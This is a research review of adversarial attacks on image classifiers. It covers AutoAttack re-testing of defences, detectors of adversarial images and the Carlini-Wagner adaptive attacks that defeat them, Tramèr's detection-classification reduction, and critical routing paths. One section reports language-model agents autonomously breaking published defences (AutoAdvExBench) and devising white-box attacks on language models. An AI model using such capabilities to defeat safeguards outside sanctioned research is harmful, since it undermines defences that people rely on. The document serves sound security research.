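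Classifiers with random components also proved less accurate under attack than reported. In all nine tests of six such classifiers, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original paper had. The difference exceeded ten percentage points in seven tests, and in one of them accuracy fell from 47.6 to 9.92 per cent. The random choices again made single gradients unreliable, a problem the ICLR study had explained two years earlier.

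Croce and Hein traced some of the other failures to very large logits. Suppose the correct class's logit is 200 higher than every other logit. The probability of any other class is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for the number format that most networks use, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes zero, and PGD stops changing the image. Dividing all the logits by the same constant would restore the gradient without changing any predictions.

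On one CIFAR-10 classifier with this problem, an attack using cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.30 to 79.67 per cent, while AutoAttack's four attacks together reduced it to 40.22 per cent. AutoAttack avoids this failure by including a loss that divides the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant therefore does not change this loss.

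### Automated testing by language models

By 2025, later analysis had shown that more than 30 peer-reviewed defences were ineffective. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents, which can write and run programs on their own, could do this analysis. The strongest combination of agents broke 37 per cent of real defences and 87 per cent of simplified ones written as teaching exercises. The best single model reported, Claude Opus 4, broke 30 per cent of the real defences. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises (75 compared with 79 per cent) but broke only 13 per cent of the real defences.

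In an earlier version of the study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe building the test from a search of more than 600,000 papers. They found 211 different defences with public code and could run the code from 46 papers. This gave them 51 real implementations, and they added 24 exercises. An agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to alter the images within a fixed limit. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its accuracy on the originals.

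The best agent in that version broke 11 of the 51 real defences. It got 31 of them into a form it could run, obtained gradients for 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent could take steps but never found out why they failed. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions missing from it.

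The 37 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many defences are flawed. Some defences probably survived because their code was old or untidy. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack in their benchmark does not conclusively refute a defence, because they may have used poor settings or simplified versions.

The scores also come from 2025 models and probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could build on a library of earlier methods devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. They did much worse without the library. The ICLR study and its successors already provide a large collection of such methods for image classifiers.

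## Can a retrained classifier recognise adversarial images?

Most of the defences that failed re-testing were meant to make the classifier label adversarial images correctly, by altering either the classifier or its input. Detection looks easier, because a system that recognises an adversarial image can refuse to label it or pass it to a person without working out what the original showed. In early 2017, three groups trained networks to detect adversarial images.

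### Three designs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial images must differ statistically from the training images, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. They expected that a network could learn the difference, and gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial images:

1. They trained a first network on ordinary images.
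2. They made adversarial versions of the training images against that network.
3. They trained a second network on both sets, with every adversarial image in the new class. These images made up a third of each batch.

They used FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes one pixel at a time, each time choosing the pixel that most pushes the network towards a chosen wrong class. They tested the retrained networks by attacking them directly. On MNIST, the networks caught 99.9 per cent of FGSM images at a budget of 0.3 and 83.8 per cent of JSMA images. They wrongly flagged about 0.5 per cent of ordinary digits, and clean accuracy fell from 99.2 per cent to between 98.0 and 98.8 per cent.

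In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones. This detector was right more than 99 per cent of the time on images made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They then applied FGSM a second time, against the detector. It still flagged the adversarial images, and it also flagged almost every ordinary image altered in this way. Gong and colleagues concluded that adversarial images were difficult to disguise. But the test was weak, because the second attack made the same kind of change that the detector had learned to recognise.

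*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) describes the third design, which reads activations inside the classifier, as the later path-based detectors do. The researchers froze a trained classifier, attached a small network to one of its layers, and trained this network to distinguish ordinary images from adversarial ones, using equal numbers of each. On CIFAR-10, the detector was right more than 80 per cent of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30 per cent. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

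On ten classes from ImageNet, detection accuracy was at least 85 per cent except against an iterative l2 attack at its smallest budget, where the detector did no better than guessing. A detector trained on larger changes made by the same attack reached 78 per cent accuracy on those images, so they were detectable and the first detector's training had failed.

### Attacks missing from the training data

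All three groups found that a detector could miss attacks that differed from those used to train it. Gong and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 detector on FGSM images with a budget of 0.03. It caught essentially all FGSM images at that budget or above, but only 0.3 per cent of those at 0.01.

Changing the attack could reduce detection as much as changing the budget. When Grosse and colleagues trained the extra class on FGSM images alone, the network caught 9.6 per cent of JSMA images and misclassified the rest. When they trained it on JSMA images instead, it caught 96.6 per cent of FGSM images at a budget of 0.275. Gong and colleagues found that a detector trained on one of these attacks did not generalise to the other, although a detector trained on both exceeded 99 per cent on each.

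The best attack to train on also depended on the dataset. In the ImageNet tests by Metzen and colleagues, a detector trained on FGSM images scored 89 per cent on FGSM but 61 per cent on the l2 version of DeepFool. One trained on the l-infinity version of DeepFool scored between 81 and 91 per cent on all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks. Adding every known attack to the training data does not guarantee that a detector will recognise new ones.

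### Ten detectors re-tested

In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-tested these three designs and seven other detectors. They used the targeted l2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and gave the attacker three levels of knowledge:

- **Zero knowledge.** The attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- **Limited knowledge.** The attacker knows the detector's design and how its makers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The attacker makes a transfer attack from a copy trained on similar images.
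- **Perfect knowledge.** The attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector.

Detection rates in the table are for attackers with zero knowledge. The last two columns give the average l2 size of the change needed to fool the classifier alone, and of the change an attacker with perfect knowledge needs to fool both the classifier and the detector. A dash means the study gives no figure.

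| Detector | Test set | Detected (%) | False alarms (%) | Change, classifier alone | Change, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 98.5 | – | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 98 | – | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Either of these | CIFAR-10 | 70 | 40 | – | Under 5% larger |
| Internal activations (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 81 | 28 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The two image-based detectors worked well on MNIST against an attacker who did not know about them, but on CIFAR-10 they flagged two in five ordinary images as adversarial. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Metzen and colleagues' detector and found that it caught 99 per cent of FGSM and JSMA images, so tests with these simpler attacks had overstated how well detection worked.

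When the attacker had perfect knowledge, the attack defeated all three detectors. It succeeded every time against the two MNIST detectors, with changes only about a tenth larger than before. Defeating Metzen and colleagues' detector took changes 34 per cent larger, but the altered pictures still looked identical to the originals.

Keeping the trained detector secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half, trained a network with the extra class on each half, and attacked one of the networks. The resulting images fooled the second network 98 per cent of the time. The success rate was the same for undefended networks, where the average change to an image was only 4 per cent smaller.

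Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector relied on a statistical difference specific to MNIST, where border pixels are almost always zero and typical attacks make them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. Another detector measured how typical an image's internal features were of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80 per cent of adversarial images scored as more typical than their originals. These results undermine the argument that adversarial images must be recognisably different. Even if one attack leaves a statistical trace, another need not leave the same one.

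### One more network to fool

A detector is itself a classifier with two classes, "ordinary" and "adversarial". If it is a neural network, its output has a gradient with respect to the image, and an attacker can follow that gradient as easily as the original classifier's.

Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into a single classifier with one extra class. The ordinary classes keep their logits, and the extra class gets

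(detector's score + 1) × highest ordinary logit

where a positive detector score means "adversarial". Suppose the ordinary logits are 6, 2 and 1. With a detector score of 0.5, the extra class gets 9, which is the highest value, so the combined classifier flags the image. With a score of −0.5 it gets 3, and the first class wins. An attacker who wants the second class to win now has an ordinary targeted attack to carry out. Any image that makes the combined classifier choose the second class has fooled both networks.

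An attack's success depends on the formula it uses. One of the ten detectors ran the classifier repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off and flagged images on which the predictions disagreed. It still caught 60 per cent of adversarial images when the attack used the same kind of formula, which a designer could have mistaken for robustness. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that would fool many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98 per cent of the time. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, because on CIFAR-10 it made the necessary change about five times larger, though still invisible.

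Metzen and colleagues had foreseen an attacker who knew the detector. At each step, their attack adds two gradient signs, one that makes the classifier's error worse and one that makes the detector's error worse:

(1 − σ) × sign(classifier gradient) + σ × sign(detector gradient)

The weight σ balances the two goals. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the attack reduced the detector's accuracy nearly to chance while keeping the classifier's below 30 per cent. The researchers then trained the detector on new examples of this attack, choosing σ at random each time. After this training, the detector was right more than 70 per cent of the time for every value of σ.

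This is adversarial training applied to the detector, and it shares the weakness that the result depends on the strength of the training attack. The budget in this test was only one brightness step out of 255. Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that had been trained in the ordinary way, so their result does not directly refute the adversarially trained one.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, question whether a defence should have to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it. An attacker can learn a lot about a classifier by sending it images and reading its answers, but a detector's output may never leave the system. They agree that detectors trained on known attacks do poorly on unknown ones, and prefer detectors that model only ordinary images. Their point about secrecy is reasonable for the weights of a particular detector,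 but less reassuring for the three designs here, because in the limited-knowledge attack the attacker needed only the general design and some similar training images.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can score well in tests and still be of little use where attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are adversarial, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary images. Out of 10,000 images:

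- 100 are adversarial, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are ordinary, and the detector flags 495 of them.

About 15 per cent of the alarms are right (90 of 585). On a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, which is how Metzen and colleagues measured accuracy, the same detector would classify 92.5 per cent of the images correctly. If only one input in 1,000 were adversarial, fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be right.

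The share of alarms that are correct depends most on the false-alarm rate. Cutting that rate from 5 to 1 per cent raises the share from 15 to 48 per cent, whereas catching every adversarial image would raise it only to 17 per cent. At the rates Carlini and Wagner measured for Metzen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10 (81 per cent of adversarial images caught, with a false-alarm rate of 28 per cent), about 3 per cent of alarms would be correct.

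Carlini and Wagner therefore advised researchers to report both detection and false-alarm rates, and at least the share of adversarial images caught when the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. They also recommended testing with strong iterative attacks, showing that the detector withstands attackers who know how it works, using other datasets besides MNIST, and publishing the code, which the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not done. Miller and colleagues point out that the ten-detector study did not itself consistently report false-alarm rates. This makes its results for attackers unaware of the detector harder to interpret, but doesn't affect its results for attacks that fooled the classifier and detector together.

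False alarms can also depend on where the ordinary data come from. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector for particle physics, trained on simulated collisions and adversarial versions of them. At strict thresholds, it accepted only about 80 per cent of real, unaltered collisions recorded in 2012. When the researchers retrained the detector, it repeatedly classified some of the same unaltered collisions as adversarial, so chance variation in training could not explain the errors.

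### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that robust detection is not fundamentally easier than robust classification. The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, so a system cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

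Anyone with such a system can build a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2 and never rejects an image:

1. Run the system on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that one.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose a pixel's original value is 100 and the system is robust up to eight brightness steps away. An attacker changes the value to 104, and the system rejects it. The search covers 100 to 108, which includes the original, so it is certain to find an accepted value. Every value in that range lies within eight steps of 100, so any label the system gives there must be correct. The same argument holds for whole images under any measure of distance in which two changes of ε/2 add up to at most ε.

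The search makes the classifier impractical. In a small colour image with 3,072 values, a search distance of 4/255 allows nine settings for each value, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. Gradient methods could search faster but might miss the right image.

A construction in the other direction turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever some image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves the value from 100 to 108. A classifier that is robust up to four steps still labels 104 correctly. If the classifier mislabels 108, the detector rejects the image because 104 is within four steps and has a different label. The detector also rejects ordinary images on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy is no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

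### What the proof implies for published claims

The first construction would turn a detector with 90 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 into a classifier with 90 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255. In 2021, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79 per cent at 4/255.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave separate error rates, Tramèr subtracted the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and clean error from 100 per cent. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20, 19 and 5 per cent, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56 per cent. That figure is for an l2 budget of 4, while the best classifier reached only 10 per cent at a budget of 2.

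Here are the results for six of the other claims, starting with that of Grosse and colleagues:

| Test set and detector's budget | Robust accuracy implied by the claim (%) | Best classifier at half the budget (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.5 | At least 98 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 2.9 | At least 75 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 4/255 | At least 96 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | At least 66 | 79 |
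| ImageNet, l-infinity 10/255 | At least 76 | 30 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 2/255 | At least 30 | 55 |

The published results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any then known, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the designers had tested only attacks that did not adapt to the detector. The comparison treats the results as if they covered every attack within the budget, which some of the designers had not shown.

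The classifier from the construction uses an enormous search, and nobody has proved that such a search cannot make a classifier more robust. Tramèr doubts that it would, because the search uses no additional training images and robustness seems to be limited more by a shortage of training data than by a shortage of computation. On this view, a detector that beats the best classifiers at half its perturbation budget deserves the same scrutiny as a classifier that beats them outright.

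The test catches only claims that are too good, so a claim that passes may still be wrong. The test can't be used on a detector known only by its AUC, which doesn't give the error rates at any particular threshold. It also doesn't apply to attackers who don't know about the detector. Stickers and other patches are excluded too, because their sizes, as usually measured, don't add in the way the proof requires.

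The factor of two also means that detectors could be useful. Among defences with mathematical guarantees, the best detector in Tramèr's comparison had a proven robust accuracy of 37 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best classifier had 39 per cent at 4/255. That detector runs efficiently, so in this case designers had achieved almost as much robustness in practice as the second construction gives in theory.

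## How are critical data routing paths found, and what do they reveal?

In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), Wang, Su and colleagues identified the channels a prediction depends on, from the first layer to the last. Their main aim was to explain how a trained network reaches its decisions, but they also applied the method to detecting adversarial images. Metzen and colleagues' detector had used the activations of a single layer for that task.

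A channel is critical if switching it off badly damages the network's performance. An image's critical data routing path, or CDRP, consists of the critical channels in all the layers. The method for finding it, distillation guided routing, adapts distillation, in which a small network is trained to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. Here the small network is the original with most of its channels turned off and its weights unchanged.

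### One gate for each channel

The method gives every channel a control gate, a number that multiplies the channel's whole output. A gate of 0 removes the channel, 1 leaves it unchanged, and a higher value amplifies it, which lets the remaining channels compensate for those removed. Wang and colleagues ruled out negative gates, which would reverse the sign of a channel's output and make the network behave in ways it never did before.

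For each image, the program looks for the gates that minimise

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ × (sum of all the gates)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the full network assigns to class i, and qᵢ is the probability from the network with gates. The first term is the cross-entropy between the two predictions. The second term penalises large gates, and Wang and colleagues set its weight γ to 0.05. The method does not use the correct label, so it also works on images the network misclassifies. For an adversarial image, it finds the channels that lead to the wrong answer.

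Suppose a network with two classes and three channels gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With all three gates at 1, the prediction is unchanged. The cross-entropy is 0.325 (it would be zero only for a completely certain prediction) and the penalty is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, for a total of 0.475. If gates adding up to 1.6 give probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, the cross-entropy rises slightly to 0.336, but the penalty falls to 0.08. The total is 0.416, so the sparser path is better. If gates adding up to 0.8 gave 0.6 and 0.4, too much would have been cut, and the total would be 0.591, higher than with all the gates at 1.

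The balance is different in a real network. VGG-16, the main network in the study, has 4,224 channels in its 13 convolutional layers. With every gate at 1 the penalty is about 211, far more than a typical cross-entropy, so the program could lower the total by removing channels even if the answer changed. Wang and colleagues therefore added a rule that the top prediction must stay the same. The full procedure for one image is:

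1. The program runs the full network and records its probabilities and its top class.
2. It sets every gate to 1.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the gates, updates them, and moves any value outside the range from 0 to 10 back to the nearest limit.
4. It runs the network with the new gates. If the top class is unchanged and the loss is the lowest so far, it saves the gates.
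5. It repeats the third and fourth steps until it has made 30 updates. If no set of gates kept the top class, it sets them all back to 1 and treats the whole network as the path.

The updates use a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, so each update also includes nine tenths of the previous one. If a channel has no effect on the prediction, only the penalty acts on its gate. That gate falls by 0.005 in the first step and by almost 0.05 in each of the later ones. Under the usual momentum formula it reaches zero at step 29, so thirty steps are only just enough to remove an idle channel.

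The program then joins the gates from all layers into one list, which serves as a description of the image. Because it keeps the size of each gate, the list holds more information than a record of which channels are on or off.

### How much of the network a prediction needs

Wang and colleagues ran the method on ImageNet photographs and compared it with two simpler ones, which repeatedly remove the 2 per cent of weights or channels with the smallest weights or activations until the top prediction changes. The table includes results for two other networks, taken from the study's supplementary material. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five most probable.

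| Network | Method | Share kept (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Full network | 100 | 90.0 |
| VGG-16 | Distillation guided routing | 13.5 | 88.5 |
| VGG-16 | Removal by weights | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| VGG-16 | Removal by activations | 88.8 | 84.9 |
| AlexNet | Full network | 100 | 78.7 |
| AlexNet | Distillation guided routing | 22.4 | 77.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Full network | 100 | 92.6 |
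| ResNet-50 | Distillation guided routing | 12.0 | 89.1 |

Top-1 accuracy is the same for every method because none of them may change the top prediction. Top-5 accuracy is more informative because the other four predictions can change. Part of the advantage over the simpler methods, which only remove channels, probably comes from the gates' ability to amplify them too.

To check that the selected channels mattered, Wang and colleagues returned to the full VGG-16 network and switched off each image's critical channels, starting with those that had the largest gates. Switching off the top 1 per cent, which is five or six channels or 0.13 per cent of the network's total, lowered accuracy by 33.8 percentage points, from 70.8 to about 37 per cent. Switching off the whole path, about a seventh of the network's channels, lowered accuracy almost to zero. The first result is stronger evidence, because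 removing a seventh of the channels without retraining would do serious harm whichever ones were chosen.

### Paths of ordinary images

The gates in the early layers of VGG-16 contain little information about an image's class. Wang and colleagues plotted the gates of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, one layer at a time, so that images with similar gates lay close together. Images of different classes were mixed together in the early layers and formed separate groups in the later ones. Two standard clustering methods, which group the gates without using the labels, also produced clusters that matched the true classes better in deeper layers.

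Paths also vary within a class. Among images of the tench, a freshwater fish, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed squatting anglers holding their catch. A third contained mainly hard-to-classify images, including a rotated one. Images of bald eagles split into close-ups of the head, a single bird perching against a clear background, and an image of two distant birds in a tree.

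Wang and colleagues then asked 400 online workers to judge such groupings for 100 classes. In 52 per cent of the answers, the groups based on gates looked more consistent than groups based on the activations of the network's last pooling layer. The activation-based groups looked more consistent in 22 per cent, and in the rest the workers saw no difference. Against an earlier method that puts a gate on every neuron, the result was 38 to 35 per cent, too close to separate the two. But the earlier method needs about 13 million numbers to describe an image in VGG-16, while Wang and colleagues' method needs about 4,000.

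### Where an adversarial path turns off

To find where in the network the path of an adversarial image diverges from that of its original, Wang and colleagues made adversarial images with ten FGSM steps towards a chosen wrong class. They then measured, layer by layer, how closely the gates of each adversarial image correlated with those of its original and with those of 50 ordinary images of the target class.

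In one example, the attack made the network classify a photograph of a tabby cat as "car wheel". The gates in the early layers resembled those for the original photograph, but in higher layers they became less like those and more like the gates for real car wheels. An untargeted attack that made the network answer "borzoi", a breed of dog, produced a similar pattern. When the target was "tiger cat", the paths hardly differed, because the network uses many of the same channels for tabby cats and tiger cats.

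The method partly determines how such a path ends. It selects gates that reproduce the network's prediction, which for this adversarial image is "car wheel", so the gates near the output should resemble those for car wheels. For a detector, the more useful finding is that the same path's early gates resemble those for cats.

Evidence from a method without gates supports the general pattern. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) compared activations in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Adversarial images lay on average 26 per cent farther from images of their original class than those images lay from each other, and 27 per cent closer to images of the target class than images of the two classes normally are to each other. A neuron that appeared to recognise birds' heads in ordinary photographs responded to adversarial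 images of other objects that the network classified as birds, but not to adversarial images of real birds.

### The detector

Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell from the list of gates whether an image was ordinary or adversarial. They tried a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, as well as AdaBoost and gradient boosting, which build a classifier from simple parts, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

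In three experiments, the training set held one, five or ten ordinary images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, along with an adversarial version of each image. The test set held one new image per class and its adversarial version. Wang and colleagues chose the attack targets by randomly reshuffling the classes. They ran each of these three experiments five times. The table gives the AUC for VGG-16 by the number of training images per class. Its last column gives the result of a larger experiment from the supplementary material, with 50,000 ordinary test images.

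| Classifier | 1 image | 5 images | 10 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.905 | 0.919 | 0.915 | 0.922 |
| AdaBoost | 0.887 | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.908 |
| Random forest | 0.879 | 0.894 | 0.904 | 0.929 |

The detector needs few examples: fifty times as many training images raised the AUC of gradient boosting only from 0.905 to 0.922.

Wang and colleagues write that all three classifiers beat earlier work "by a large margin", citing an AUC of 0.847 from Dong and colleagues. But the two tests differed in important ways. Dong and colleagues modelled the last-layer features of each class with a normal distribution and flagged any image whose features were improbable for its predicted class. They fitted these distributions only to ordinary images, whereas the path detector was trained on adversarial examples from the same attack used to test it. Dong and colleagues also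 made their adversarial images differently, by attacking three networks at once and aiming for the ten least likely classes.

The comparison also looks less favourable when it includes other networks:

| Network | Path detector, 1 to 10 images per class | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.722 to 0.785 | 0.817 |
| VGG-16 | 0.879 to 0.919 | 0.847 |
| ResNet | 0.912 to 0.935 (50 layers) | 0.926 (18 layers) |

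The older, simpler detector scores higher on AlexNet. The path detector clearly outperforms it only on VGG-16, and even there the cause is uncertain because the attacks and training differed.

### What the detection test left out

Wang and colleagues tested the detector only on targeted iterative attacks. They left out untargeted attacks because these mostly end in a class similar to the original, and they had already found that the paths of similar classes are hard to tell apart. This was a reasonable way to study the effect, but it excluded the cases the detector was likely to handle worst. An attacker who only wants the classifier to be wrong could choose a similar class.

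The changes to the images were probably large as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten steps of 0.01 can change a pixel value by up to 0.1, more than six times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Some of the 2017 detectors had already missed smaller changes. Wang and colleagues also reported only AUCs, not false-alarm rates.

The study did not test an adaptive attack either, in which an attacker who knows about the detector looks for an image that fools the classifier and also has ordinary-looking gates. Finding such an image would be difficult because the gates come from a 30-step search and decision trees have no usable gradient. But several defences presented at ICLR 2018 relied on similar obstacles, and attackers got past them by approximating the gradient. *Ptolemy* (2020) reported adaptive attacks on a different path-based detector.

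The search is also slow to run on every incoming image, which is one of the reasons *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* gives for replacing it.

### Can a path contain channels that the image never used?

The method assumes that if a small part of the network gives the same answer as the whole, that part must have produced the original answer. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that this doesn't follow, because of "dead" neurons, whose output is zero for the image in question. A dead neuron contributes nothing to the original prediction, but removing another neuron that was suppressing it can make it active.

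A network with four neurons is enough to show the problem. For some image, neurons a and b in the first layer have the values 2 and 3. The second layer computes

c = max(0, a − b) and d = max(0, b − 1)

and the output is c + d. In the full network, c is 0 and d is 2, so the output is 2. All of it comes from b through d.

Removing b raises c to 2 and lowers d to 0, but the output is still 2. A path made of a and c therefore reproduces the output, although c was inactive in the original network and a had no influence on the output. The path made of b and d is just as small and gives the same output, so a search for the smallest part of the network that preserves the output could select either path, even though the original network used b and d.

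Khakzar and colleagues measured how often this happens in VGG-16, using 1,000 ImageNet images and the top tenth of neurons selected by each method. They wrote one pruning program to find irrelevant paths deliberately, by always removing the least important neuron that is still active. About 69 per cent of the neurons it selected had been dead on the original image. This shows that the objective permits very misleading paths, but it is not an estimate for ordinary pruning.

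The paths found by distillation guided routing depended on the gates' starting values. When all the gates started at 1, as in the original method, about 8 per cent of the selected neurons were originally dead. Random starting values between 0 and 1 produced paths that differed much more from the set of neurons active in the original network. Wang and colleagues did not discuss the starting value.

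The four-neuron network suggests why the gates' starting values matter. If every gate starts at 1, a small change to the gate of a or c does not change the output, so only the penalty acts on those gates and they shrink. Turning down b or d does change the output, and the cross-entropy term counteracts this. The search therefore keeps b and d. If the gates start at random values, b's gate may be so low that c is already active, and the search can then keep the wrong pair.

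### Selecting neurons by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues proposed choosing neurons by how much they contribute to the output of the intact network. Their simpler version scores each neuron by

|activation × gradient of the output with respect to that activation|

which approximates the effect of removing the neuron. In the example, b scores 3 × 1 = 3 and d scores 2 × 1 = 2. Neuron a scores 0 because c blocks its only route to the output, and c scores 0 because its activation is zero. A dead neuron can never be selected. The scores need only one pass through the network, whereas distillation guided routing needs 30 steps. A second version averages the gradient over 50 passes, as the activations rise from zero to their actual values.

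To see what information a path carries, the researchers restricted the network to that path and generated an image to maximise its response. For a photograph of figs, paths chosen by contribution produced an image with recognisable figs, even when they contained only 2 per cent of the neurons. Most pruned paths produced something like noise, but distillation guided routing with gates starting at 1 was an exception. For a photograph of a bird, that method's top neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to feathers, while the top neuron chosen by contribution responded to the bird's eye.

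They also used the contribution-based paths to identify the pixels that mattered most to a prediction, then deleted those pixels and retrained the network on what was left. Accuracy fell much further than when they chose the pixels by applying the same scores directly to the input. This is good evidence that the selected neurons carry information the network needs.

Much of the earlier work holds up despite this criticism. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that paths found with gates starting at 1 still roughly contain the critical neurons, which they think explains why Wang and colleagues found meaningful patterns. The 8 per cent figure may also not apply exactly to the original method, which has a gate for each channel, whereas Khakzar and colleagues describe one for each neuron. A channel contains many neurons and is dead only if all of them are.

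The detection scores don't depend on whether all the gates belong to channels that the image used, because a detector only needs the gates of ordinary and adversarial images to differ. The explanations do depend on this. Before saying that a particular channel caused an error, a researcher has to check that it was active in the original network.

### Tracing individual errors

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) worked on a similar idea for a different purpose in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They built AEVis, a visual tool that helps experts work out why a network misclassified a particular image, and designed it with members of the team behind the winning attacks in the NIPS 2017 competition. Those experts had been treating the most active neurons as the most important, which could mislead them. For example, in a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog with a ball, the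 most active part of the network responded to the ball.

Liu and colleagues call the critical neurons and the connections between them a datapath. To find it, they look for the smallest set that preserves the prediction:

(change in the predicted probability)² + λ × (number of feature maps kept)²

Testing every possible set would take far too long, so the program makes three simplifications. It treats each layer separately and leaves the others intact, it lets each feature map have any weight from 0 to 1, and it uses a single gradient to estimate the effect of removing a map.

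For example, removing each of a layer's three feature maps might lower the probability by about 0.6, 0.25 and 0.05. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1/n² for a layer of n maps, which is 0.011 here. If the program can only keep or drop each map, keeping the two strongest gives the lowest objective value, about 0.047 (0.05² + 0.011 × 4). Keeping all three gives 0.1, and keeping only the strongest gives about 0.101 (0.3² + 0.011).

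Both methods look for a small part of the network that preserves its prediction. Distillation guided routing adjusts the gates of all layers together and checks that the top predicted class stays the same. The datapath method needs only one gradient calculation, but it chooses the maps in each layer as if every other layer were complete, so the combined selection may not reproduce the prediction. The datapath method can also find one path for a whole set of images, which helps because the path of a single image may be unrepresentative. For a close-up of a panda's face, the most critical maps included detectors for the face, eyes and ears, while for a set of panda images they also included a detector for the black-and-white body.

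### The panda and the monkey

In their main case study, Liu and colleagues examined the 101-layer network ResNet-101. It correctly classified 96.3 per cent of 1,000 competition images, but only 0.9 per cent of their adversarial versions. An expert chose a panda image whose adversarial version the network labelled as a guenon monkey, and added ten more panda images misclassified in the same way. The expert then compared the datapaths of the 11 originals with those of their adversarial versions.

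In the first layers, the activations along the two paths were almost identical. At one layer the similarity dropped sharply, and it kept falling towards zero in later layers. The feature map that differed most at that layer normally responded to black patches resembling a panda's ear. It responded to the original picture but not to the altered one. In the next layer, a map that detects panda faces also did not respond to the altered picture.

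This explained why the network no longer classified the image as a panda, but not why it classified it as a monkey. The expert compared the altered image with images of real monkeys and found that a map for monkey faces responded strongly to the top right corner. That corner contained a dark strip with a lighter strip on each side, much like the face of a guenon.

Another picture showed a cannon that the network classified as a racket with probability 0.997. The map for large wheels had stopped responding, and others had detected the head and throat of a racket. When the expert tried the panda picture on VGG-16, which the attacker had not used to make it, the network classified it as a beagle, apparently because it confused the panda's black ear with a dog's nose.

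These accounts are plausible, but they depend on an expert's interpretation of a few pictures. A firmer test would restore the ear detector's response and check whether the label changed back to "panda". AEVis was not designed to detect adversarial examples automatically, and Liu and colleagues mention detection only as future research.

### More than one path for the same image

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in an extended study with the same title, reported that an image may have several equally good datapaths. In a small CIFAR-10 network, they extracted two for the same picture of a deer. Each included a different feature map that detected a deer's head, and the program could select either. The paths extracted for two images can therefore differ even if the network processed both in the same way, which makes an adversarial image look more unusual than it is.

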